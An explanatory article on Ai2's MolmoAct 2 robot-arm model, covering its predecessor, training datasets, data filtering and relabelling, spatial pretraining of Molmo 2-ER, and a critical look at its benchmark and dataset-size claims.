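# MolmoAct 2, Ai2's open foundation model for robots

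## What is MolmoAct 2, and what came before it?

MolmoAct 2 is an AI model that controls robot arms. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, released it on 5 May 2026. The model takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary words and the current positions of the robot's joints. It outputs commands for about one second of movement. The arm carries out those commands, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

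Ai2 claimed in its announcement, *MolmoAct 2* (2026), that the model beats capable proprietary systems on standard tests, handles various real-world tasks without extra training for each, and runs up to 37 times faster than its predecessor. With the model, Ai2 published more than 720 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot at work, which it called the largest open dataset of that kind. It also admitted two weaknesses. The model plans 10 to 30 moves at a time and the robot executes the whole batch, so the arm cannot adjust midway if it bumps into something. The model also works out of the box only on the three kinds of robot that dominate its training data.

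In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) identify four problems with existing robot models: the best ones are closed, the open ones need expensive hardware, those that reason before acting respond too slowly, and success rates are too low to rely on even after training on the task at hand. To improve on the first MolmoAct, they gave the underlying vision model extra training in spatial reasoning, collected and cleaned new robot data, and published a tool that converts motion into tokens. They also rebuilt the connection between the language part of the model and the part that produces motion, and reduced the computation needed to predict depth, or how far away things are. A variant called MolmoAct 2-Think predicts depth before acting, while the base model goes straight from images to motion.

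### Teaching a robot by demonstration

Traditionally, an industrial robot runs a program that engineers wrote for one task. The program moves the gripper through fixed coordinates, perhaps with a vision routine tuned to one known part. This works well on a production line, where clamps hold every part in the same place. In a kitchen, mugs come in different shapes and get left in different places. Roboticists call these programs brittle because differences like these can break them, and each repair takes more engineering. Robotics and Automation News (2026) described MolmoAct 2 as part of a broader industry effort to move away from task-specific programming.

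Imitation learning replaces the program with examples. A person drives the robot through the task by remote control, called teleoperation, while software records the camera images, joint positions and operator's command many times a second. One complete recording is called a demonstration, episode or trajectory, and it comes with a short instruction that describes the task. During training, a neural network receives the images, joint positions and instruction from one moment of a recording and predicts the operator's next command. The training procedure then adjusts the network to shrink the difference between the predicted command and the real one. After enough repetitions, the network can drive the robot itself.

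The method takes up operators' time, and it trains the network only to copy commands, with no signal about whether the mug ended up on the shelf. If a small error moves the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, the next prediction is likely to be worse, and errors accumulate.

In robotics, a policy is any system that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, whether a hand-written program or a trained network. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, cameras and control scheme. A policy outputs a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the embodiment. The numbers may be target joint angles on one robot and small shifts of the gripper on another, so a policy trained for the first is useless on the second without further training.

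### From images and words to motion

MolmoAct 2 belongs to a family of robot policies that grew out of language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, a small unit of text, from the tokens before it. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. In the usual construction, as described in *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025), an image encoder turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts those lists into a form the language model can process along with text. Such a model has already learned from web data what a dishwasher looks like and what "next to the plate" means. Robot demonstrations are too scarce and expensive to teach all of that from scratch.

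A VLM cannot move a robot arm because it hasn't learned which commands the robot accepts or how the robot responds to them. Further training on demonstrations teaches it both, and the result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). In The AI Economy's *Ai2 Bets on MolmoAct to Help Robots Navigate the Real World*, Ranjay Krishna, who leads computer vision research at Ai2, explained that the first MolmoAct takes an image and a command such as "put the plate in the dishwasher" and outputs changes to the robot arm.

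The simplest way to make a language model produce motion is to write motion as tokens. In the first MolmoAct, one action of a single arm consists of seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. Lee and colleagues divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave every bin its own token. They set the ends of each range at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the data, so that a few extreme movements would not stretch the bins. The model then predicts an action as seven tokens, in the same way that it predicts words.

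Running a large model for every tiny movement takes too long, so most recent policies predict a short sequence of future commands at once, called an action chunk. In MolmoAct 2, a chunk covers one second, so it contains 30 commands for a robot that takes 30 a second and 10 for a robot that takes 10.

Ai2 most often compares its own model with π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence published in 2025. The tests also include π0.5's predecessor, π0, and a variant of π0 called π0-FAST. The word "proprietary" in Ai2's announcement could mislead, because Fang and colleagues count π0.5 among the few models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained network. Physical Intelligence has not released the training data or procedure, so outsiders can run the model but cannot rebuild it.

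### The first MolmoAct

Ai2 launched the original MolmoAct on 12 August 2025. It had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and was built on Molmo, Ai2's open VLM. In the launch post, *MolmoAct* (2025), Ai2 argued that language models reason mostly in written words, which describe movement poorly. It therefore designed MolmoAct to work out its actions through spatial steps, and coined the term "action reasoning model" for this design.

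The model produced three things in order, each as a string of tokens:

1. **Depth.** A grid of 100 tokens describes how far away each part of the scene is. Each token is one of 128 codes for a pattern of depth.
2. **A path in the image.** One to five points mark where the gripper is now and where it should go by the end of the task.
3. **Actions.** The model outputs the movement commands as binned numbers.

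Each step depends on those before it. If I is the image, T the instruction, d the depth tokens, τ the path and a the action, the model computes

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) × p(τ | I, T, d) × p(a | I, T, d, τ).

Ordinary robot recordings don't contain depth maps or paths, so Lee and colleagues used other models to generate them. Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates distance from a single photograph, produced the depth maps, and another network compressed each map into 100 codes. For the paths, they asked Molmo to point to the gripper in every frame of a recording, then connected the points.

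This design lets people inspect the intermediate steps. GeekWire highlighted that the system previews its movements before acting and lets an operator adjust them. A user could draw a path on the camera image for the arm to follow. Lee and colleagues tested this with a clean bowl, a dirty bowl and a deliberately vague instruction to pick up "the bowl". Over 15 trials, redirecting the arm with a drawn path scored 75%, 33 percentage points more than redirecting it with words. They also reported that, because a line on a flat image carries no depth, the arm often followed the line correctly from the camera's view but drifted towards or away from the camera.

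Ai2 trained the model on 26.3 million samples, mostly from public robot datasets, compared with the roughly 900 million Physical Intelligence had used for π0. Ai2 then added 10,689 demonstrations of its own, which five full-time operators recorded with a single Franka arm over two months (Ai2 later said three). They covered 93 tasks, from closing a laptop to cleaning a toilet, in homes and on tabletops. The average recording lasts about seven seconds, and the whole set totals 22 hours.

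The main result came from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that many VLA developers now report. It puts a simulated Franka arm in front of household objects, with one camera facing the scene and one on the wrist. It has four suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations: Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects appear, Goal varies what the robot should do with them, and Long combines several steps. Developers normally train their model on those demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks, and the simulator checks whether the arm achieved the goal. A LIBERO score therefore measures how well a model learns tasks it has practised. It is weak evidence of how the model would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen, and it doesn't measure how the model handles the friction, glare and worn parts of a real robot.

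MolmoAct averaged 86.6% on LIBERO, ranging from 95.4% on Object to 77.2% on Long. Lee and colleagues reported this as the highest average in their comparison, just ahead of π0-FAST at 85.5%, but they included only models that, like MolmoAct, generate actions token by token. Fang and colleagues published LIBERO results a year later in which π0, a 2024 model that generates continuous motion, scored 94.2%.

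At launch, Ai2 also cited a 72.1% success rate on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tests for common robots, as evidence of what MolmoAct could do after its initial training. According to the detailed results, MolmoAct reached that rate after further training on data from the robot being tested. Without that training, it scored 59.3% on the same tests, below three of the rival models.

The most serious practical problem was speed. On LIBERO, with one Nvidia H100 (a data-centre processor), each call to the model took 6.7 seconds. In the 2025 LIBERO runs, a call produced eight commands, or 0.8 seconds of motion at the benchmark's rate of ten commands a second. At that speed, a real robot would stand still most of the time. The three-step design caused most of the delay, because the model had to generate the whole depth grid and then the path, one token at a time, before it could produce the first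 command. Lee and colleagues acknowledged the delay and suggested faster inference methods or smaller models.

### The three robots

Three embodiments recur in the training data and the tests of MolmoAct 2.

The SO-100 and its close relative the SO-101 are low-cost single robot arms from Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models. Hobbyists and students post recordings from these arms online. Every owner mounts the cameras differently, so the recordings have no standard view of the scene.

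YAM stands for "Yet Another Manipulator". Ai2 mounts two of these arms at a table, with one camera overhead and two close-up cameras. Fang and colleagues say the whole setup, including the table, costs under $6,000. Using two arms makes tasks such as folding a towel much easier, and roboticists call this kind of work bimanual.

The third is a single Franka arm, the type Ai2 used for its 2025 recordings. Here it has two cameras beside it and one on its wrist, the standard setup for DROID, a large public dataset of demonstrations from many real settings. Any policy trained on DROID can in principle run on any robot with this setup, which makes it convenient for comparing models from different laboratories. DROID's robots take 15 commands a second, and the other two types take 30.

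### How certain is a success rate?

Most results for these robots are success rates. Someone sets up the scene, starts the policy, records whether it completed the task, then resets the scene and repeats. This is slow on a real robot, and Ai2's tests commonly use 15 trials per task, which is few enough for luck to strongly affect the success rate.

If a policy succeeds in a fraction p of n independent trials, the standard error of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical gap between the measured success rate and the long-run rate. In one test by Fang and colleagues, a Franka arm controlled by MolmoAct 2 put a pipette in a tray in 13 of 15 trials. Here p is 0.867, so the standard error is √(0.867 × 0.133 / 15), or about 9 percentage points.

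The usual shortcut for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives 69% to 104%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives roughly 62% to 96%. The 87% in the results table is therefore compatible with a policy that fails anywhere from one time in 25 to more than one time in three. A rival with 5 successes in 15 would have an interval of about 15% to 58%, entirely below this one. A rival with 8 in 15 would have an interval of 30% to 75%, which overlaps it.

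Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. Simulation makes such numbers practical. With the 2,000 trials that Ai2 ran on LIBERO in 2026, a success rate of 87% has a standard error of less than one point. Even 2,000 trials can be too few to separate models with similar scores. If MolmoAct and π0-FAST had each completed 2,000 trials in 2025, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would have been roughly 1.1 points, the same as MolmoAct's lead.

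The formula accounts only for chance variation between trials under fixed conditions, not for a choice of objects or camera positions that happens to suit one model. Some percentages in this field are average scores rather than success rates, because testers award partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for reaching an object and half a point for picking it up. The 75% for steering with a drawn path is one of these averages. The arm earned the full score, for lifting the correct bowl, in 7 of the 15 trials.

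## What robot data was it trained on?

The first MolmoAct learned mostly from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of public recordings from dozens of robotics laboratories. Fang and colleagues considered the public data too poor for a model that people would run on real robots. They write that recordings in Open X-Embodiment vary widely in quality, that many in DROID contain pauses or failed attempts, and that hobbyists often upload theirs with a placeholder instead of an instruction. They also found no good public recordings of the two-armed YAM setup. They therefore recorded new data for YAM and filtered existing data for the SO-100/101 and the Franka arm.

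### The YAM recordings

The new dataset, MolmoAct 2-Bimanual YAM, holds about 34,500 demonstrations totaling more than 720 hours, over 30 times the 22 hours that Ai2 recorded for the first MolmoAct. Ai2 gathered the new dataset in two months with Cortex AI, a robotics data company that later also tested the finished model. They limited how many times an operator could retry after a failure and how long the arms could stand idle, because a network trained by imitation also learns to copy failed attempts and pauses.

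The recordings cover more than 28 tasks from homes, factories and coffee shops, including folding clothes, untangling cables, clearing tables, scanning groceries and packing medication. The objects and their positions vary between recordings. Demonstrations last 75 seconds on average, compared with about seven seconds in Ai2's 2025 recordings, so many show a whole job rather than a single grasp. The part of the dataset that one outside group used to train π0.5 has a similar average. The group's model card, *π0.5: YAM bimanual fine-tune on MolmoAct2 data*, lists 11.35 million frames in 5,145 recordings, which is about 74 seconds each at 30 frames a second.

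The dataset's 720 hours cover 28 tasks, or roughly 26 hours per task, which is a lot of practice at fairly few tasks. The spread is also uneven. *MolmoAct2 · BimanualYAM Training Data*, an independent analysis of the released instructions, sorts them into 18 families of tasks. Clearing tables, folding clothes and scanning items make up about 48% of the instructions, though this is only a rough guide to how much of each task the model saw, because it counts instructions rather than hours. The analysis found no pouring. Fang and colleagues show that the model can learn to pour tea with further training, but anyone who wants a pair of YAM arms to do this will have to supply the demonstrations.

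### Is it the largest open dataset of its kind?

Near the top of its announcement, Ai2 calls the YAM data the largest open-source two-armed "tabletop" dataset. It repeats the claim without the word "tabletop" further down the page and in the abstract of the technical report.

Without that word, the claim was already false when Ai2 made it. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot (2025) had released AgiBot World Beta on 1 March 2025, with more than a million recordings of two-armed robots at work, totaling 2,976 hours. Some of those robots had multi-fingered hands, but the recordings made with ordinary grippers alone total about 2,400 hours, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

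AgiBot World may not count as "tabletop", because its robots can drive around. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes them as more than 100 humanoids on mobile bases, recorded in 106 scenes. Someone with a strict idea of "open" could also object to the dataset's licence, which forbids commercial use, and to the requirement that users give their contact details before downloading.

RoboMIND 2.0 is harder to rule out. Five months before Ai2's release, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented its 310,000 two-armed recordings, totalling more than 1,000 hours, and said the full dataset was public. In 290,000 of those recordings, more than eight times Ai2's number, the arms were fixed to a tabletop. But the gap in hours is smaller. If all the recordings were equally long, the tabletop ones would total about 935 hours, compared with Ai2's 720. The other 20,000 recordings show mobile robots,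 which may take longer over their tasks, but they would have to average about 50 seconds each, compared with about 12 seconds across the whole dataset, to bring the tabletop total down to 720 hours.

Fang and colleagues include neither dataset in the table that supports their claim. The table lists five others, three of them open, and the largest of those three has 10,000 recordings. Ai2's dataset is the largest in the table. It was probably also the largest open dataset for YAM arms, since the only other YAM entry is a closed dataset of 200 hours.

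Even that narrower record lasted less than two months. In June 2026, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced ABC-130K in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. It has almost five times as many hours on the same arms. (The download page, XDOF's *ABC-130k*, lists 3,591 hours and 130,703 recordings, which differ slightly from the paper's totals.) Two more large releases followed in September. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) published 1,718 hours from another two-armed robot in *FineART*. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes the other release, the PrimeBot dataset, which combines robot recordings with others that people made using handheld grippers.

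| Dataset | Release | Recordings | Hours | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World Beta | March 2025 | over 1 million | 2,976 | two arms on a mobile base |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | December 2025 | 310,000 | over 1,000 | six types, mostly fixed to a table |
| MolmoAct 2-Bimanual YAM | May 2026 | 34,500 | over 720 | two YAM arms |
| ABC-130K | June 2026 | 134,806 | 3,553 | two YAM arms |
| FineART | September 2026 | 40,543 | 1,718 | two Trossen arms |
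| PrimeBot | September 2026 | – | 1,500 | two-armed robots and handheld grippers |

A bigger dataset isn't always more useful to someone with a particular robot. Allshire and colleagues note that AgiBot World comes from a $30,000 robot, and they name Ai2's dataset as the closest to their own. ABC-130K also covers a much wider range of tasks, with 195.

### Hobbyists' recordings

For the SO-100 and SO-101, Ai2 recorded nothing itself. It took public datasets that owners of these arms had uploaded to Hugging Face and filtered them in four stages:

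1. Remove datasets with missing fields, invalid numbers or corrupt files.
2. Remove datasets that people had recorded to evaluate a model.
3. Remove datasets with an unsuitable licence or software version.
4. Remove datasets that score too low on TOPReward, an automatic measure of whether the robot did what the instruction asked.

According to the technical report, the collection started with 1,660 datasets, and TOPReward removed 438, leaving 1,222. The 1,660 had presumably already passed the first three stages. The final collection has 38,059 recordings from 377 contributors, totaling about 184 hours. About three quarters of that time comes from the older SO-100. Most datasets have two camera views, but 230 have only one and six have four.

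Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, developed the score to get around a weakness of vision-language models. Someone who wants to know how far a robot has got with a task can show a VLM the video and ask for a percentage. Open models do this badly, and Chen and colleagues suspected that they understand the video well enough but are poor at producing numbers. TOPReward therefore never asks for one. It gives the VLM the video, a statement that the robot in it completes a certain task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. It then reads off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

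r = log p("True" | video, instruction).

The score is −0.69 if the VLM gives "True" a probability of 50%, and −4.6 if the probability is 1%. The method needs no training on robot data.

To test TOPReward, Chen and colleagues scored successful recordings at several points and checked whether the score rose as the task progressed. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the scores are in perfect order and 0 means no relation. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation averaged 0.94 over 497 recordings from four kinds of robot, including the SO-100/101. An older method, which asks the model for percentages, reached 0.32 with the same model. TOPReward's results depend heavily on the choice of VLM, and with Ai2's own Molmo2-8B it reached 0.62. A score that simply rose with time would do well on this test, so they also paired videos with the wrong instructions and found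 that the score responds to the instruction.

Ai2 used the score to choose which datasets to keep. It averaged the scores of three sampled recordings from each dataset and kept the dataset if the average exceeded a threshold, which it had set using datasets that people had checked by hand. This depends on the absolute level of the score, whereas the correlation only tests the order of scores within one video. Three recordings are also a small sample, since the datasets Ai2 kept have 31 on average, so an unrepresentative sample could pass a careless contributor's dataset or fail a careful one's. A clean recording with the instruction "lerobot_test" might also fail because of its label alone, unless Ai2 had rewritten the label first. Chen, Duan and three others worked on both TOPReward and MolmoAct 2, so Chen and colleagues' tests are not an independent check of the filter, though that is no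 reason to distrust it.

### DROID without the pauses

The third dataset is a cleaned-up version of DROID, the public Franka collection. Fang and colleagues kept only successful recordings with at least one valid instruction. They used an existing list of idle frames to cut pauses, leaving stretches of movement that last at least one second. The cleaned-up dataset has 74,604 recordings and 17.8 million frames, or about 329 hours at 15 frames a second.

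Pauses in the training data waste storage and, worse, can leave a real arm stuck if the network learns to copy them. Once the arm stops, the next image looks the same as the last one, so the network again predicts no movement.

The DROID filter was much less strict than the one for hobbyists' data. It kept almost all of the about 75,000 successful recordings in some form. People had already written three instructions for 95% of the successful recordings.

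### New instructions from a vision-language model

The instructions were a problem in all the other data. The YAM dataset had only 34 different instructions for tens of thousands of recordings, and BC-Z, an older public dataset in the mixture, had 104 for 39,350. A network that always sees the same sentence for the same task may not learn to use the details of the wording. Some instructions in the hobbyists' data were meaningless, such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run".

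Fang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, an open VLM, write new instructions. For each recording, they gave the VLM the original instruction and 12 evenly spaced frames from every working camera. They asked it for a command that covered all of the robot's actions, with attention to the colours and positions of objects, and that mentioned a grasp only if the wrist camera showed the gripper closed on something. To vary the style, software picked a random length between 5 and 25 words for each instruction.

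The number of distinct instructions across all the robot data rose from 71,121 to 146,485. Nearly all of the original variety came from DROID and BridgeData V2, another public dataset, so the other datasets gained the most. The YAM data went from 34 distinct instructions to 11,448. The SO-100/101 data went from 707 to 16,205 in the same comparison, but a separate count for the final dataset gives 12,818. The percentages beside the larger number imply roughly 48,000 recordings instead of 38,059, so Ai2 probably rewrote and counted the instructions before it finished filtering. If so, the total for the data it kept would be up to about 3,400 lower.

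A higher count reflects more varied wording, not necessarily more accurate instructions, because asking for a different length each time is enough to produce different sentences for identical recordings. The independent analysis of the YAM labels also found many near-duplicates, especially among instructions for charging devices, of which only about one in five was unique.

The method leaves room for several kinds of error:

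- **Missed actions.** Twelve frames from a 75-second recording are more than six seconds apart. The arm could pick something up and put it down again between two of them.
- **Invented or missing steps.** A VLM that has to write almost exactly 20 words about a simple task may pad the sentence with details that aren't there. With a limit of five words, it has to leave steps out of a long one.
- **Inherited mistakes.** The prompt presents the original instruction as the task. If the contributor wrote the wrong one, the VLM may repeat it in better English.
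- **Confused directions.** "Left" in one camera view can be "right" in another, and the hobbyists' cameras have no standard position.

Occasional random mistakes in the new instructions mostly weaken the link between words and movements, but consistent ones, such as swapping left and right, would teach the robot to do the wrong thing. Fang and colleagues report the number of distinct instructions and how the choice of verbs changed, but no error rate. They could have estimated one by having people check a few hundred of the new instructions against the videos.

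Automatic labelling is common. Hou and colleagues, for instance, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the steps of long tasks in RoboMIND 2.0. For FineART, Choghari and colleagues used a more expensive method, in which one team of people wrote the labels without help from a VLM and another checked a sample of them. FineART has about 13 labels per recording, each tied to a particular stretch of the video, while Ai2's YAM data has one instruction for the whole recording. In FineART's tests, a policy trained on the finer labels followed spatial instructions in 100% of trials, compared with 32% for an otherwise matching policy trained without them. The tests used a different model and robot from Ai2's, but they suggest that policies could learn more from Ai2's recordings if the labels were more detailed.

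### The training mixture

During training, Ai2 drew examples from each source at a fixed rate, regardless of the source's size. Robot recordings made up 90% of the examples. Each of the three main robots supplied 30% of those recordings, and older datasets supplied the remaining 10%.

| Source | Hours | Share of all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two YAM arms | over 720 | 27% |
| SO-100/101 | 184 | 27% |
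| DROID (Franka) | about 329 | 27% |
| BC-Z, BridgeData V2, RT-1 and Ai2's 2025 recordings | – | 9% |
| Images, video and text without robot commands | – | 10% |

Equal shares give each hour of data in the smaller datasets more weight. If the software samples evenly within each dataset, an hour of hobbyists' recordings comes up about four times as often as an hour of YAM recordings. This keeps the large YAM dataset from dominating, but the data with the most varied quality is repeated most often.

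The remaining 10% of the data keeps the model from forgetting what it learned before training on robot data. A little under half of it comes from the data for Molmo 2, Ai2's general VLM, and an equal share comes from the spatial questions used for Molmo 2-ER, the specialised version on which MolmoAct 2 is built. The rest is plain text.

For robot recordings with several cameras, the software also shuffles the order of the views for each recording. Otherwise the network might learn to rely on one order, such as the overhead view first, and fail for a user who connects the cameras in a different order.

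After training the model on the full mixture, Ai2 made a separate version for each of the three robots by training it further on that robot's data alone. The YAM and SO-100/101 versions used the rewritten instructions. The DROID version did not, because Fang and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with other models trained on DROID.

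## How was its vision model taught to judge space?

Before training MolmoAct 2 on any robot recordings, Ai2 trained its underlying vision-language model further on spatial questions. Ai2 started from the 4-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Molmo 2 as a model for video understanding and "grounding", which means linking words to particular places in an image. Ai2 named the retrained model Molmo 2-ER. ER stands for embodied reasoning, which means working out what a robot needs to know about its surroundings.

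General VLMs learn mainly from captions and questions about what a picture contains. A caption may describe a mug beside a plate, but it rarely includes the distance between them or whether a second mug would fit, and a robot arm depends on such details. Fang and colleagues list four skills that general VLMs get little training in: judging real distances, finding free space, following an object from one camera view to another, and understanding the shape of a scene.

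Molmo 2 scored 76.9% on Point-Bench, a test of pointing to things in an image, and none of the closed models in Ai2's comparison did better. It did much worse on two tests of spatial judgment, scoring 18% on Where2Place, which involves finding an empty spot where an object could go, and 26.1% on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about distances, sizes and layout in videos of rooms.

### The added examples

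Ai2 took the extra training data from existing datasets and used at least two sources for most skills so that the model would not adapt to one style of question.

| Skill | Examples | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 1.3 million | SAT, RoboPoint-QA, RefSpatial, VST-P, VSI-590K |
| Pointing | 780,000 | RoboPoint, RefSpatial |
| Questions about video | 703,000 | VSI-590K, SIMS-VSI, RoboVQA |
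| Matching several views | 700,000 | SenseNova-SI, VST-P |
| Reasoning about simple artificial scenes | 150,000 | CLEVR, GRiD-3D |
| Detecting objects | 100,000 | RoboPoint |

Fang and colleagues give the total as 3.3 million, but these rows add up to about 3.7 million. The lower total probably leaves out SAT and RoboPoint-QA, because their text gives no count for either, and the counts it gives for the other sources add up to 3.33 million.

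In the pointing examples, the model takes an image and a request and outputs the coordinates of a point. The point marks either an object described in the request or a free space. The finished robot model outputs motion instead of points, but moving a gripper to where a cup should go still involves finding the exact spot.

Distance is hard to judge from a single photograph because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. A zoom lens also makes everything look closer. VST-P corrects for differences between lenses by converting its images to the view of one standard virtual camera. An object of a given size at a given distance then always takes up about the same number of pixels, so the model can learn a consistent relation between an object's distance and its size in the image.

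In the multi-view examples, the model has to match what appears in different pictures. Some of these examples pair a view through the eyes of a person doing a task with a view from an outside camera. Matching views is also necessary with a pair of YAM arms, whose three cameras may all show the same cup from different sides and at different sizes.

For video, SIMS-VSI uses recordings of a simulated walk through a scene. The simulator stores the position of every object, so software can compute the answers to questions about distance, direction, object count and order of appearance. RoboVQA uses real-world recordings of long tasks, labeled by people. Its questions, such as which step should come next or what is about to happen, are closer to a robot's job.

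In robot instructions, as in everyday speech, "left of the chair" can mean left as the camera sees it or left from the point of view of someone sitting in the chair. Ordinary image data rarely records which one the speaker meant. GRiD-3D has 100,000 examples that use the object's own front and left.

### Two stages of training

Ai2 could have added the new examples to Molmo 2's original data and repeated the whole training. To save computation, it continued from the existing model in two stages, a recipe that Fang and colleagues call "specialize-then-rehearse":

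1. **Specialise.** The model trained for 20,000 steps on the spatial examples, plus 8% plain text to preserve its language skills. This took 16 H100 processors, a small number by the standards of the field.
2. **Rehearse.** The model trained for another 1,500 steps on a mixture of 46% spatial examples, 46% data from Molmo 2's original training and 8% plain text.

The second stage counters catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A network stores all its skills in the same parameters, so training only on spatial questions can damage the parameters the model needs for captions or for tracking objects in video. The second stage corrects this damage by bringing back some of the old, general examples. These include long videos and large sets of images, so Ai2 raised the maximum input length from 4,200 tokens to 16,384 for this stage.

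To choose the balance, Fang and colleagues kept text at 8% of the mix and tried giving spatial data 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the rest. They tested each version on spatial benchmarks and the general ones from Molmo 2, and found that an even split gave the best compromise.

They chose the setting using the same 13 spatial benchmarks on which they then reported the final scores. This makes those scores look slightly better than they should, but the effect is probably small compared with the reported improvement, since there were only four settings to choose from.

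### Scores on 13 benchmarks

Molmo 2-ER, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 63.8% across the 13 benchmarks, 17 points more than Molmo 2 at 46.8%. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking, a closed model for robot reasoning, came second with 61.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best open model from another developer, scored 61.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57.9%.

The table compares Molmo 2-ER with the highest score that any other model reached on each benchmark.

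| Benchmark | Molmo 2 | Molmo 2-ER | Best open model outside the Molmo family | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Bench | 76.9 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 73.3 |
| RefSpatial | 52.5 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| RoboSpatial-Point | 13.9 | 32.0 | 62.3 | 31.1 |
| Where2Place | 18.0 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| BLINK | 50.8 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 71.3 |
| CV-Bench | 64.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| ERQA | 46.3 | 46.8 | 41.5 | 59.0 |
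| EmbSpatial | 67.0 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| MindCube | 37.6 | 57.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 |
| RoboSpatial-VQA | 57.9 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 79.3 |
| SAT | 50.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| OpenEQA | 46.9 | 44.7 | 49.3 | 64.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 26.1 | 74.5 | 63.3 | 52.9 |

Molmo 2-ER leads all the other models, open and closed, on four of the 13 benchmarks (Point-Bench, BLINK, CV-Bench and VSI-Bench) and ties with Molmo 2 for first on RefSpatial. Fang and colleagues write that it outperforms all the others on nine, which is true only if the closed models are left out and the tie counts as a win. Nine is also the number of benchmarks on which it beats Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking. It beats GPT-5 on eight.

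The extra training did not help on every benchmark. Scores barely moved on Point-Bench and ERQA and fell by about two points on OpenEQA. Qwen3-VL-4B, a model of similar size, still scores almost twice as high on RoboSpatial-Point.

Some of the leads are also tiny. All the SAT scores are multiples of two thirds of a point, which is consistent with a test of 150 questions. If the test is that long, Molmo 2-ER (78.0%) answered only two more questions correctly than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking (76.7%).

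### Did the training data resemble the tests?

Four of the benchmarks are closely related to the training data. SAT and RefSpatial each supplied both training examples and a test. The group that made the RoboPoint training data also made the Where2Place benchmark. Some of the people who made VSI-Bench also worked on the VSI-590K training data, and both VSI-Bench and the SIMS-VSI training data contain questions about distance, direction and order in video.

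Developers often publish a training set and a separate test together, so this doesn't mean that test questions leaked into the training data. But a model that has practised hundreds of thousands of questions of one type also learns their format, such as which units to answer in and what kinds of objects come up. GPT-5 may have had no such practice, so part of the gap between the two models could reflect familiarity with the test.

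The gains were largest on three of these four benchmarks: 48 points on VSI-Bench, 36 on Where2Place and 28 on SAT. The score on the fourth, RefSpatial, stayed at 52.5%, although Ai2 used 580,000 RefSpatial examples.

Leaving out all four is a rough way to check how much they matter. On the remaining nine, Molmo 2 averages 51.3% and Molmo 2-ER 63.4%. The improvement shrinks from 17 points to 12 but is still large, so Molmo 2-ER seems to have learned more than the format of particular tests.

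The lead over Google's model is much less secure, because it comes almost entirely from VSI-Bench. Without that benchmark, Molmo 2-ER averages 62.9% and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking averages 62.6%, which suggests that a small open model roughly matched Google's specialised one.

Fang and Duan, the MolmoAct 2 report's two lead authors, also helped create Point-Bench. But the original Molmo 2 already scored 76.9% on it, so their involvement has little bearing on what the spatial training achieved.

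### Does it help a robot act?

A VLM could get better at answering questions about space without becoming a better basis for a robot policy. Fang and colleagues tested this directly once, in simulation, by training Molmo 2 and Molmo 2-ER on the demonstrations from LIBERO Long, the multi-step suite. Both models trained for 60,000 steps with the same settings and produced motion as tokens. Neither had the action expert, the smaller network that, in the finished MolmoAct 2, generates continuous motion from the VLM's internal state.

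The policy built on Molmo 2 succeeded in 77.6% of trials, and the one built on Molmo 2-ER in 83.6%. If each had 500 trials, as each suite did in Ai2's main LIBERO test, the gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. Chance variation between trials is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, because the table gives only one result for each model.

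Fang and colleagues conclude that spatial training "transfers directly" to predicting actions. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the content of the spatial data and how much from the 21,500 additional training steps. A third policy, built on a Molmo 2 trained for just as long on general data, would have separated the two effects.

It is also unclear how much of the gain remains in the full model. The finished MolmoAct 2 scores 93.2% on LIBERO Long, after training on large amounts of robot data that neither policy in this experiment had seen. It may have learned some of the same spatial skills from that data, in which case a better VLM would matter less.

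### Molmo 3

The closed models in Ai2's comparison are now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a jump in spatial reasoning large enough that an OpenAI employee had the model paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. A win over GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of how Molmo 2-ER would compare with the best models of December 2026.

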